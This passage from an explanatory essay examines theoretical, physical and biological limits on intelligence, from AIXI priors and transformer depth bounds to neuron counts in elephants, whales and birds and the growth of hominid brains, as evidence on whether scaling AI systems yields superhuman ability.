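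The Legg-Hutter score is a useful way to define general intelligence but a poor way to locate the human level, because its ranking of agents also depends on a convention. The score uses the length of programs, which depends on the "reference machine" that runs them. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that, on a suitably chosen machine, AIXI scores close to the minimum and any computable agent can score close to the maximum. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related example, the "dogmatic prior". An AIXI agent with this prior begins almost certain that it will never receive another reward if it departs from some arbitrary policy. It therefore never experiments or discovers its mistake.

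### No-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems, which can seem to rule out general intelligence, show that no algorithm outperforms any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems of a given type (*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, 2011). For example, suppose the task is to predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. For every string in which a given sequence is followed by 0, there is another in which the same sequence is followed by 1. If all strings count equally, every predictor is right half the time, including a network with a trillion weights.

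However, a uniform average over all strings is mostly an average over noise. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there aren't enough short programs. By contrast, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the real world "massively structured". If simpler patterns get more weight, as they do in the Legg-Hutter score, some algorithms outperform others. The treatise acknowledges that this is hard to justify without circularity, since arguing that induction will work because it has worked before is itself induction. But human learning relies on the same assumption, so the circularity is no reason to think that machines must stop at the human level.

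The theorems still matter for the scaling claim because they imply that making a system larger cannot make up for a lack of suitable built-in preferences among possible patterns. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that neural networks have suitable preferences, because the problems people care about share much of their structure and the networks' preferences match it well.

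### What a transformer of fixed depth cannot compute

A transformer takes the same number of steps to produce each token, no matter how hard the question is. In GPT-3, information passes through 96 layers, and most of the work within each layer happens in parallel. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that this confines a transformer of fixed depth to a class of problems called TC⁰. A circuit of simple components can solve these problems in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input, with a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Their proof assumes limited numerical precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical computer uses.

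TC⁰ probably excludes some problems that look easy. One is state tracking, which requires repeatedly updating a small amount of information, such as the positions of five cups as someone shuffles them a thousand times. Another is graph connectivity, which requires deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Most specialists believe that a circuit with a fixed number of steps cannot solve either problem for inputs of every length, but nobody has proved it.

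Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar restrictions on any design that engineers can scale up massively. Training at that scale requires doing many calculations at once, and a design suited to this cannot also perform long sequences of steps where each step depends on the one before.

The restriction concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it leaves open what a model can do with inputs of a realistic size. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, found that a model's depth needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. For example, applying 1,024 shuffles one after another takes 1,024 steps, but a parallel machine can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, leaving 512, then 256, and so on until one remains after ten rounds. Doubling the number of shuffles adds only one round.

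For an input of n symbols, their construction for state tracking needs this many layers, with the logarithm rounded up:

layers = 4 × log₂ n + 5

By this formula, a model with 32 layers can handle 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000 because they don't round the logarithm.) Their construction for graph connectivity also works by doubling. It first finds all pairs of points with a path of one link between them, then two links, then four. It needs 18 + 2 × log₂ n layers for n points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. But the input must include n³ blank tokens as working space. That is about two million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so memory would limit the size of the graph long before depth did.

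Extra width cannot replace the missing depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed depth remains in TC⁰ even when its width grows as any fixed power of the input's length. Widening the network lets it do more in each round but doesn't add rounds. When they trained models on a version of the cup problem, each doubling of the width let the models handle only about seven more symbols.

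This can be reconciled with the finding of Kaplan and colleagues that the balance between width and depth hardly affects the loss. Loss is an average over ordinary text, in which few words depend on hundreds of successive changes, so two models could have nearly the same loss and still differ greatly on long chains of reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that width may matter more for tasks that require a lot of knowledge or divide easily into parallel parts.

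These results support part of the scaling claim, since they show that increasing a transformer's depth allows it to solve harder problems. They don't guarantee that training will find the right weights. Logarithmic depth also probably isn't enough for every problem. For example, a transformer of that depth could not compute the output of an arbitrary circuit of logic gates unless every problem that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently can also be solved very quickly in parallel.

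### How written-out reasoning changes the result

A model can also perform more sequential steps by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next token, so the model can write down the order of the cups after one shuffle and use it to work out the order after the next shuffle. How much this helps depends on the number of written steps.

If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model stays within TC⁰. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track state, as Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their further result that a transformer with a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning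 time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, and so any computer program, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit if it writes about as many tokens as the circuit has gates. Designers can also make a model run the same layers repeatedly without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such looped models can perform every deterministic computation that written reasoning can, in the same number of iterations.

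A model can reason for longer by using more inference compute, without any change to its architecture. A small model that does this can sometimes solve a problem that a larger model cannot solve when it answers at once. The architecture still limits how long a model can reason, because the written steps have to fit in the context window unless the model can store them elsewhere.

People face a similar limit. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in under a second can involve not many more than a hundred sequential steps, which is close to the number of layers in GPT-3. People also use pen and paper for long calculations, so the theorem about fixed depth doesn't imply that machines will always be less capable than humans.

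### Brute-force search

Suppose a problem consists of n yes-or-no choices and only one combination works. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ checks. A computer that has time for 2⁶⁰ checks can handle 60 choices. A million is about 2²⁰, so a computer a million times as powerful can make about 2⁸⁰ checks and handle 80 choices. Multiplying its power by another million raises the number of choices to only 100.

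A better algorithm might avoid some of this work. Researchers have studied the question most closely for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. A smaller c would increase the number of variables an algorithm can handle only by a constant factor. A million times more computation would add about 20 variables if c were 1 and about 40 if c were one half.

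In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had refuted the hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, puts the exponent in the new algorithm's running time at roughly n × log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. Fortnow had not checked the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Impagliazzo and Paturi were helping organise an independent review with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams says the result could make much more efficient computing possible, while Impagliazzo expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field.

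The refutation makes no difference to searches of any practical size. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that a weaker hypothesis remains plausible, which rules out much faster algorithms, such as one that takes 2^√n steps. With such an algorithm, the same millionfold increase in computation would raise the number of variables from 3,600 to 6,400.

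All these hypotheses concern the hardest cases, and many real problems are easier. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently. If a system has learned to make two out of every three choices without searching, the computation that covers 60 choices by brute force will cover 180. A larger network might therefore help by improving the system's judgement about where to search. The theory of search doesn't predict how quickly that judgement improves with size, so researchers have to measure it by experiment.

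### Forecasts of chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless once they reach 32 times their initial size. That takes five doublings, so the forecast lasts ten days. If the measurements become a thousand times more accurate, the errors need about ten more doublings to reach the same size, so the forecast lasts about thirty days. Another thousandfold improvement would extend it to about fifty.

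These twenty extra days are an upper limit on the gain from better data, because flaws in the forecasting model would reduce it and because, in the real atmosphere, small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of the measurements, but could not recover details that nobody measured. Genewein and colleagues include the finite precision of measurements among the fundamental limits on prediction and control.

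Control doesn't always require long forecasts. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature without predicting the weather, and a pilot who can correct the course every minute needs to look only a short way ahead. A system that can act quickly might achieve its goals even in a world it can't predict far in advance.

### Signal speed, energy and heat

The parts of a larger machine take longer to communicate, and no signal travels faster than light. Bostrom calculated how large a system could be if a signal had to travel between any two of its parts and back within 10 milliseconds. This allows 5 milliseconds in each direction. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, so the greatest possible distance is:

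120 m/s × 0.005 s = 0.6 m

A sphere of that diameter has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres, about eighty times that of a human brain, although other constraints limit biological brains well before that point. For signals at the speed of light, the distance is:

300,000,000 m/s × 0.005 s = 1,500 km

The corresponding volume is 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. Bostrom gives 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet, which is consistent with signals travelling at roughly 70% of the speed of light. By either figure, the electronic system could have more than a billion billion times the volume of the biological one.

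The calculation assumes a delay that suits a brain, and a faster machine would have to be smaller. If the round trip could take no more than 10 microseconds, a thousandth of that delay, the machine could be only 1.5 kilometres across. During one cycle of a 2-gigahertz processor, light travels 15 centimetres. Engineers could still build an enormous machine, but its distant parts would have to work independently most of the time.

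Computation also requires energy. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) gives this as 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and reports that an experiment confirmed the limit in 2012. The estimates in Sotala's survey of the computing speed needed for a human-level mind range from 10¹¹ to 10²⁵ operations per second. If each operation erased a thousand bits, the minimum power would be less than a millionth of a watt for the lowest estimate and 28 megawatts for the highest. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, could use even less energy but might have to run more slowly, according to *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023).

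The available energy also limits a computer's speed. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* gives the maximum as 4E/h operations per second, where E is the energy and h is Planck's constant. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied an equivalent formula to a one-kilogram computer that could use all the energy in its mass, and obtained 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Nobody knows how to build a computer that comes close to this speed.

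Heat is a more immediate problem for engineers. As a machine grows, its volume increases faster than the surface area through which heat can escape. Designers must then improve the cooling, run the parts more slowly or spread them out, but spreading them out increases signal delay.

### Which limits are close to the human level

The limits on signal speed and the energy of computation lie far above the human level. They allow machines with vastly more components than a brain, and even the computation in Sotala's highest estimate would require no more power than a data centre if engineers could reach Landauer's limit. The cost of hardware, electricity and cooling is likely to restrict builders much sooner.

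Logic limits people as well as machines. Genewein and colleagues list Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, and Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. These limits would give humans a permanent advantage only if the brain could do something no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require physics that no computer can simulate, but the opposite view is widely accepted.

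The limits on exhaustive search and chaotic forecasting are much closer. People already reach them with existing computers, and a far more intelligent machine would gain little by applying the same methods on a larger scale. It would have to find structure in the problem, collect better data or choose a different way to reach its goal. Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell from the known limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular aim, such as curing ageing.

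Physical experiments, such as clinical trials, also take time however fast the researchers think, unless an accurate simulation can replace the experiments. A more intelligent system could still choose more informative experiments and learn more from each result. AIXI's method of prediction makes the fewest possible errors from a given amount of data, on average over all computable environments, but nobody has measured how far human scientists fall short of it.

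## Evidence from brains of different sizes

The limits described above leave plenty of room for intelligence beyond the human level, but they don't show whether enlarging a working design is a good way to reach it. Animal brains provide some evidence. The brains of living mammals share the same main parts, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) reports that they differ more than 100,000-fold in mass. Biologists can therefore look for a measurable quantity that rises with intelligence from one species to the next.

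Brain mass is a poor guide to intelligence across species, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's. A common alternative is the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. Humans have by far the highest quotient, at 7 or 8, but it is also an imperfect guide. The African elephant's quotient is only 1.3, similar to a squirrel's, and capuchin monkeys have higher quotients than great apes, even though great apes behave more flexibly. Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, adds that brain mass rises with body mass at different rates in different groups of animals, so no single formula gives the expected brain mass for every mammal.

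The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel proposed counting neurons instead, assuming that they are the brain's basic units for processing information. Most of the argument concerns the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum. The cerebral cortex is the brain's folded outer part and handles much of perception, language and planning. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps to coordinate movement and also contributes to thinking.

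### How researchers count neurons

Neurons are too numerous to count one by one, and some regions contain far more of them than others. Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent devised a method called the isotropic fractionator, which removes the unevenness by turning the tissue into a liquid. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe the steps:

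1. Cut the brain into its main structures, and grind each piece in detergent to produce a suspension of cell nuclei.
2. Stain the nuclei and shake the liquid until they are evenly spread.
3. Count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope, and scale the result up to the whole volume.
4. Add an antibody that attaches to the nuclei of neurons, and find what fraction of the nuclei carry it.

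Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. If a sample of 100 nanolitres contains 100 nuclei, a millilitre contains a million and 50 millilitres contain 50 million. If a fifth of the nuclei carry the antibody, the piece of tissue had 10 million neurons. Some types of neuron don't react to the antibody, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats them as too few to affect the totals.

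The older approach, stereology, leaves the tissue's structure intact. Researchers cut the brain into slices, count the cells inside small, randomly placed boxes, and multiply the average cell density by the volume of the region. The two methods usually give similar results, but their results for whales differ sharply.

### The human brain as an enlarged primate brain

Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues Paul Manger and Jon Kaas compared 41 species, including 15 primates. They found that the mass of the cortex grows with its number of neurons according to two different rules:

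- primates, including humans: mass ∝ neurons^1.087
- other mammals: mass ∝ neurons^1.688

A primate cortex with ten times as many neurons as another primate's is about 12 times as heavy. In other mammals, a cortex with ten times as many neurons is about 49 times as heavy, because the average neuron becomes much larger as the number of neurons increases. In primates, average neuron size hardly increases.

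The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which 16.3 billion are in the cortex, roughly twice as many as in the cortex of a gorilla or an orangutan. Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, confirm that the human counts fit the general primate trend. This fit is central to the argument that human intelligence is largely a matter of scale. If our brain is a primate brain with more neurons, enlarging an old design may have been enough to make language and science possible.

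However, two brains with the same number of neurons can be wired very differently. Magielse and colleagues suggest looking for human specialisations in new cell types, altered organisation and patterns of connection. They report that the outer parts of the cerebellum and their links to the cortex expanded substantially in great apes and humans. The cell counts are therefore compatible with a change in design as well as size.

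### The elephant's 257 billion neurons

Elephants are a good test because their brains are larger than ours. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the cells in the brain of one adult male African elephant. It had 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex weighed 2.8 kilograms, more than twice as much as a human cortex, but contained only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number.

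The elephant's cortex follows the rule for non-primates, by which it would have to weigh about 17 kilograms to have as many neurons as a human cortex. Its cerebellum is more unusual, with nearly 45 neurons for each one in the cortex, compared with about four in most of the mammals counted earlier. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons process signals from the trunk or the very low-pitched sounds that elephants use to communicate.

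They conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex, rather than in the whole brain, accounts for human abilities. But Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed that the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum best predicts cognitive ability, and elephants have about three times as many of these neurons as humans. The elephant was therefore evidence against the earlier hypothesis, and the hypothesis about the cortex alone needs testing on other animals. Leaving out the cerebellum may also be wrong, since Magielse and colleagues cite evidence that it contributes to working memory, decision-making and social understanding.

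A count of neurons also omits their connections. Granule cells, the most numerous neurons in the cerebellum, have only about four short input branches each. The neurons in an elephant's cortex are 10 to 40 times larger than those of other mammals and may have room for many more connections. A neuron corresponds roughly to a unit in an artificial network, and a connection to a weight, so Herculano-Houzel's counts are closer to a number of units than to the number of weights, which is the usual measure of a model's size.

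### The dispute over whales

Evidence from whales might refute even the narrower hypothesis. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used stereology to count neurons in ten long-finned pilot whales, which are large dolphins. They estimated that the neocortex, which makes up most of the whales' cortex, had an average of 37.2 billion neurons, almost twice the human number by the same method. The researchers concluded that the number of cortical neurons does not explain why humans have greater cognitive abilities than whales.

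Herculano-Houzel's group had reason to doubt the figure. Whales descend from relatives of cattle and pigs, and a study of those animals, *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, led the group to predict only about 3 billion neurons for the pilot whale's cortex. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues then used the isotropic fractionator to directly count the cortical neurons in one hemisphere of one minke whale. Doubling that count gave 3.2 billion, whereas an earlier stereological study had given 12.8 billion for the species.

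| Animal | Method | Neurons in the cortex | Neurons in the cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Isotropic fractionator | 16.3 billion | 69 billion |
| African elephant | Isotropic fractionator | 5.6 billion | 250.7 billion |
| Minke whale | Isotropic fractionator | 3.2 billion | 54.2 billion |
| Minke whale | Stereology | 12.8 billion | – |
| Pilot whale | Stereology | 37.2 billion | – |

Herculano-Houzel's group suspects that the stereologists sampled too little tissue. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per animal, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million. If the samples are representative, the random error in a count of 198 is only about 7%. The ten animals also gave fairly consistent totals, between 29 and 46 billion. Small samples alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 3 and 37 billion, and a systematic error in one of the methods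 seems more likely.

Other measurements support the higher figures. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* gives an average of about 21,000 neurons per cubic millimetre in the cortex of a common dolphin. Mortensen and colleagues found about 31,000 in pilot whales, while the grey matter of the minke whale contained about 2,400 per milligram. A milligram of tissue fills nearly one cubic millimetre, so the figures can be compared. Dolphins and pilot whales are toothed whales and the minke is a baleen whale, so some of the difference may be real. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues kept the minke whale's other hemisphere, and a stereological count of it would be a good test of the two methods.

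If the higher counts are right, either whales are much more intelligent than they appear or a large number of cortical neurons is not enough for human-like abilities. The whale cortex is unusual in that one layer, which receives much of the incoming information in other mammals, is missing or poorly developed. The neuroanatomist Paul Manger has proposed that whales evolved large brains to cope with heat loss in cold water rather than to meet cognitive demands. If so, a brain could grow without becoming more intelligent.

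### Clever birds with small brains

Some birds have small brains and impressive abilities. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar abilities in animals whose brains differ greatly in size. Part of the explanation is that birds' neurons are small and tightly packed. *Bird brains* describes a survey by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, who found that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. More of those neurons are in the forebrain, and the short distances between them may speed up communication.

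This supports comparing brains by their number of neurons rather than their weight. Among birds, too, species that invent new behaviour more often tend to have more neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*.

Birds are also some of the best natural evidence for the design claim. The mammalian cortex consists of layers, whereas a bird's pallium consists mostly of clusters. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* concludes that complex thinking does not require the brain architecture of a primate, or even of a mammal. However, *NSF Workshop Report*, a 2025 review of intelligent behaviour in animals, points to layers and columns in the parts of the bird pallium that process sensory information, which suggests that some circuits work in similar ways in birds and mammals. Both kinds of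 brain are also made of living neurons, so birds show that neurons arranged differently can produce intelligence, but not that a system without neurons can.

### Brain volume and test scores among people

Comparing members of one species avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between elephants, whales and birds. Researchers measure the volume of people's brains with magnetic resonance imaging and compare it with their scores on intelligence tests. They usually express the relationship as a correlation, r, which is 0 when the two are not linearly related and 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line.

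*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reviews the main results on brain volume and intelligence. A meta-analysis of more than 8,000 people found a correlation of 0.24 between the two. Restricting it to healthy adults raised the correlation to 0.31, and using only studies with better intelligence tests raised it to 0.39. The largest single sample in the review came from UK Biobank, a British health research project. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combined four tests into a general score, which had a correlation of 0.276 with brain volume among 18,426 people aged 44 to 81.

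Other estimates are lower. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* cites a large study that found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It also suggests that older estimates were too high partly because researchers published strong results more often than weak ones. Estimates also depend on the method used. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) analysed 86 studies of more than 26,000 people because earlier meta-analyses had produced such different figures.

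The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other:

| Estimate | Correlation | Share of variation in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Large study of fluid intelligence | 0.19 | 3.6% |
| Meta-analysis | 0.24 | 5.8% |
| UK Biobank | 0.276 | 7.6% |
| Studies with better tests | 0.39 | 15.2% |

The UK Biobank figure means that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score, on average, about 4 points above the mean on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. Among people with the same brain volume, scores would still have a standard deviation of about 14.4 points, almost as large as in the whole population.

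This modest relationship may not be entirely causal, since good childhood nutrition could increase both brain volume and test scores. Comparing siblings, who usually grow up in the same household, would remove some of these shared influences. But even if the whole UK Biobank correlation were causal, brain volume would account for less than 10% of the variation in scores. Men's brains are substantially larger than women's on average, yet the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence, so other features of the brain evidently compensate for the difference in volume.

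These findings weaken the Econlib argument for multiplying the number of neurons by ten, which relies on this correlation. Within a species, a larger brain doesn't necessarily contain more neurons. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* examined 19 male mice and found that those with more brain cells had smaller cells on average, so the number of neurons couldn't be inferred from brain size. If the same is true of people, the correlation with volume is little evidence for the effect of adding neurons.

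### Why brains stop benefiting from size

Larger brains have a wiring problem. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, starts from a simple case in which every unit has a separate connection to every other unit. With U units, the number of connections is:

C = U × (U − 1)

If every unit in a network connects to every other, ten units need 90 connections, a hundred need 9,900 and a thousand need 999,000. Real brains avoid this growth by connecting each neuron to only a small fraction of the others, but the number of connections still grows faster than the number of units. According to Hofman, the human cerebrum has about three times as many processing units as a rhesus monkey's and six times as many of the long-range fibres that make up white matter. In monkeys and apes, doubling brain volume roughly doubles the grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, but multiplies the white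 matter by about 2.4. White matter takes up 9% of the brain in the pygmy marmoset and about 35% in humans. In a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, it would take up about half.

Extra wiring also pushes neurons further apart, so signals take longer to arrive. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (Wen and Chklovskii, 2005) estimated that the delay would be several seconds in a human neocortex where every neuron could connect to every other, far too slow for an animal to react to its surroundings. With dense connections between neighbours and only one long-range fibre per neuron, the delay falls to about 20 milliseconds. The paper also calculated that a fully connected group could have only about 10,000 neurons if its signals were to arrive within a millisecond. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but the difference between the two layouts is so large that it would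 remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

Hofman cites two points at which further growth would make a primate brain work less well as a whole:

- At about 2,800 cubic centimetres, twice the volume of a human brain, the folds of the cortex begin to obstruct its wiring. Fibres enter and leave each fold through an opening at its base. Beyond this size the cortex would keep gaining surface area, but the total area of the openings would shrink.
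- At about 3,500 cubic centimetres, the cortex and its wiring begin to crowd out the rest of the brain. The other parts reach their greatest volume at this point and then shrink, until at about 8,750 cubic centimetres there would be no room for them at all.

Hofman takes the second figure as the brain size at which processing capacity peaks. In a separate model he cites, the best size is about twice the human volume, and human capacity is 20% to 30% below the maximum. A brain of the ideal size in that model would process only about 25% to 43% more than ours.

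The exact limits are uncertain because they are extrapolated from trends measured in living primates to brains more than twice as large as any in the data. They also depend on the assumption that the volume of certain structures indicates how well a brain works. The elephant's brain weighs 4.6 kilograms, which shows that a brain organised differently can exceed 3,500 cubic centimetres. Hofman limits his conclusion to brains with the existing primate layout.

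### Which of these limits apply to machines

Hofman doubts that birth or energy supply limits the human brain, and regards wiring and signal delay as the main obstacles. Delay is a much smaller problem for machines because electronic signals travel much faster than nerve signals.

The number of connections also grows faster than the number of units in artificial networks, since a transformer's weights increase with the square of its width. But a chip stores the weights in memory and uses the same circuits for one after another, so it doesn't need a separate wire for each. Extra connections therefore require more memory and computing time instead of filling the space between units.

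Wiring becomes a problem again when a model is too large for one chip. If engineers divide a layer among several chips, the chips must exchange results before the next layer can begin. Suppose they double the model's width and use four times as many chips to hold the weights. Each chip does as much arithmetic per token as before, but if it needs all the numbers that represent a token, it must receive twice as many. Past a certain size, the chips could spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

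Engineers can reduce the exchange by giving each chip a smaller block of the table of weights, so that it needs only part of the list. They can also put successive layers on different chips, or use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network. These arrangements keep most of the traffic local, as the brain does with its dense local wiring and sparse long-range fibres. Hofman's limits assume a fixed arrangement, but engineers can change theirs whenever they build a larger machine.

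### What the growth of hominid brains implies

The brains of human ancestors grew quickly, and their abilities changed dramatically. About 2.5 million years ago, their brains were roughly the size of a modern chimpanzee's, and brain volume has since about tripled. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) examines what this growth implies about the returns from larger brains, using a rougher figure of four times the size of a chimpanzee's brain.

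He thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain's algorithms, meaning the way its circuits process information, and he doesn't conclude that quadrupling a chimpanzee's brain would produce a human. Evolution can change the size of an organ fairly quickly under strong selection, so he argues that if size had been the only obstacle, the path from early hominids to humans would probably have been much shorter. His view is compatible with Herculano-Houzel's cell counts, which don't measure the algorithms the cells carry out.

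Yudkowsky's main argument concerns marginal returns, the extra benefit from a little more brain. It runs as follows:

1. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which the body could otherwise spend on its immune system or on growth.
2. Natural selection favours spending energy where it contributes most to survival and reproduction. In a species near equilibrium, a little more energy should therefore bring about the same benefit wherever it goes.
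3. Suppose that better algorithms let a smaller brain do the same work. If additional thinking were of little use, or additional neurons added little to thinking, the brain should shrink and save the energy.
4. Hominid brains grew instead. Better algorithms must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may use so much more light that they spend more on lighting overall.

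The argument has a gap at the fourth step, because brains can also grow when energy becomes easier to obtain. If a better diet gave hominids more energy, they could have supported larger brains even if the benefit of extra tissue had stayed the same or fallen somewhat. The benefit could also have come from competition. If each individual gained by being slightly cleverer than its rivals, selection would favour larger brains even when each increase added little to absolute ability.

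According to Yudkowsky, the hominid record rules out the idea that human intelligence required a brain a hundred times as large as an early hominid's. This counts against models in which every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. But the record doesn't show how much intelligence a brain would gain if it grew while its algorithms stayed the same. Brain growth also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so recent evolution probably hasn't selected strongly for size. Extra tissue may no longer have improved thinking much, or better thinking may no longer have led to more surviving children. As an example of the second possibility, Yudkowsky mentions John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of his century, who had only one child.

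He concludes that, in machines, extra hardware and better algorithms make each other more valuable. He thinks adding computing power to a suitable design could lead to runaway improvement, but sees no way to estimate the probability. He considers it pointless to predict the arrival of AI from the growth of computing power alone, because the amount required changes whenever the algorithms do.

### Whether culture did most of the work

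On another view, most of the explanation lies in cultural learning rather than in the anatomy of the individual brain. Joseph Henrich and other anthropologists emphasise that people learn from one another and pass on what they learn, so each generation starts with more knowledge than the last. No single person could invent mathematics, medicine and electronics from nothing. On this account, a modest improvement in the ability to learn from others could have led to enormous differences between what humans and apes achieve.

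Yudkowsky accepts that human achievements are hard to interpret. Humans have nuclear weapons and chimpanzees don't, but there are also far more humans, and they can write. The more of the difference we attribute to population and writing, the less we can attribute to larger brains and better algorithms. But he points out that these causes depend on one another. Even if people could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, chimpanzees would probably still never understand linear algebra. Culture can multiply what individual brains are able to learn, but it adds little when those brains lack the necessary abilities.

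The important question for the scaling claim is whether culture was a threshold that can be crossed only once. If the great leap came from beginning to accumulate knowledge, a larger brain would not repeat it. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that humans are only just past the threshold, since speech is slow, teaching takes years, and much of what an expert knows dies with them. Machines that could copy complete skills to one another might gain far more from sharing knowledge than people do. The opposing argument is that the first small step may have brought most of the benefit. But he also notes that the printing press came long after writing and still seems to have had a larger effect, which is hard to explain if only the first step mattered.

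A language model learns from text that many generations of people wrote, so it benefits from accumulated knowledge without having to create its own culture. If culture accounts for most human ability, the quality and range of that text may matter more than the size of the network. A larger network might learn more from the same text, but a lack of new text could limit it no matter how many units it had.

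### What changes along with brain size

The effect of brain size is hard to isolate because other traits change with it. Hofman notes that the tripling of hominid brain volume came with an estimated doubling of the human life span, and that primates with larger brains develop for longer after birth. A human child therefore has both more neurons and more time to learn than a young ape. Similarly, when developers enlarge a network and its training data together, it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the result.

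Differences in body and way of life also complicate comparisons between species. An elephant has a trunk, a dolphin finds prey by listening for echoes, and a raven's brain has to be light enough for flight. These traits affect which parts of the brain are large and which tests the animal can take. Including more species helps separate these influences, but only one living species has developed science, and no statistical method can establish from that single case which human feature was decisive.

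Yudkowsky points out that some people have brains 25% larger than others without being superintelligent. This rules out an extremely steep relationship between brain size and intelligence near the present human size, but human brains are too similar for such comparisons to reliably predict how intelligent much larger brains would be.

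## Experiments that make language models larger

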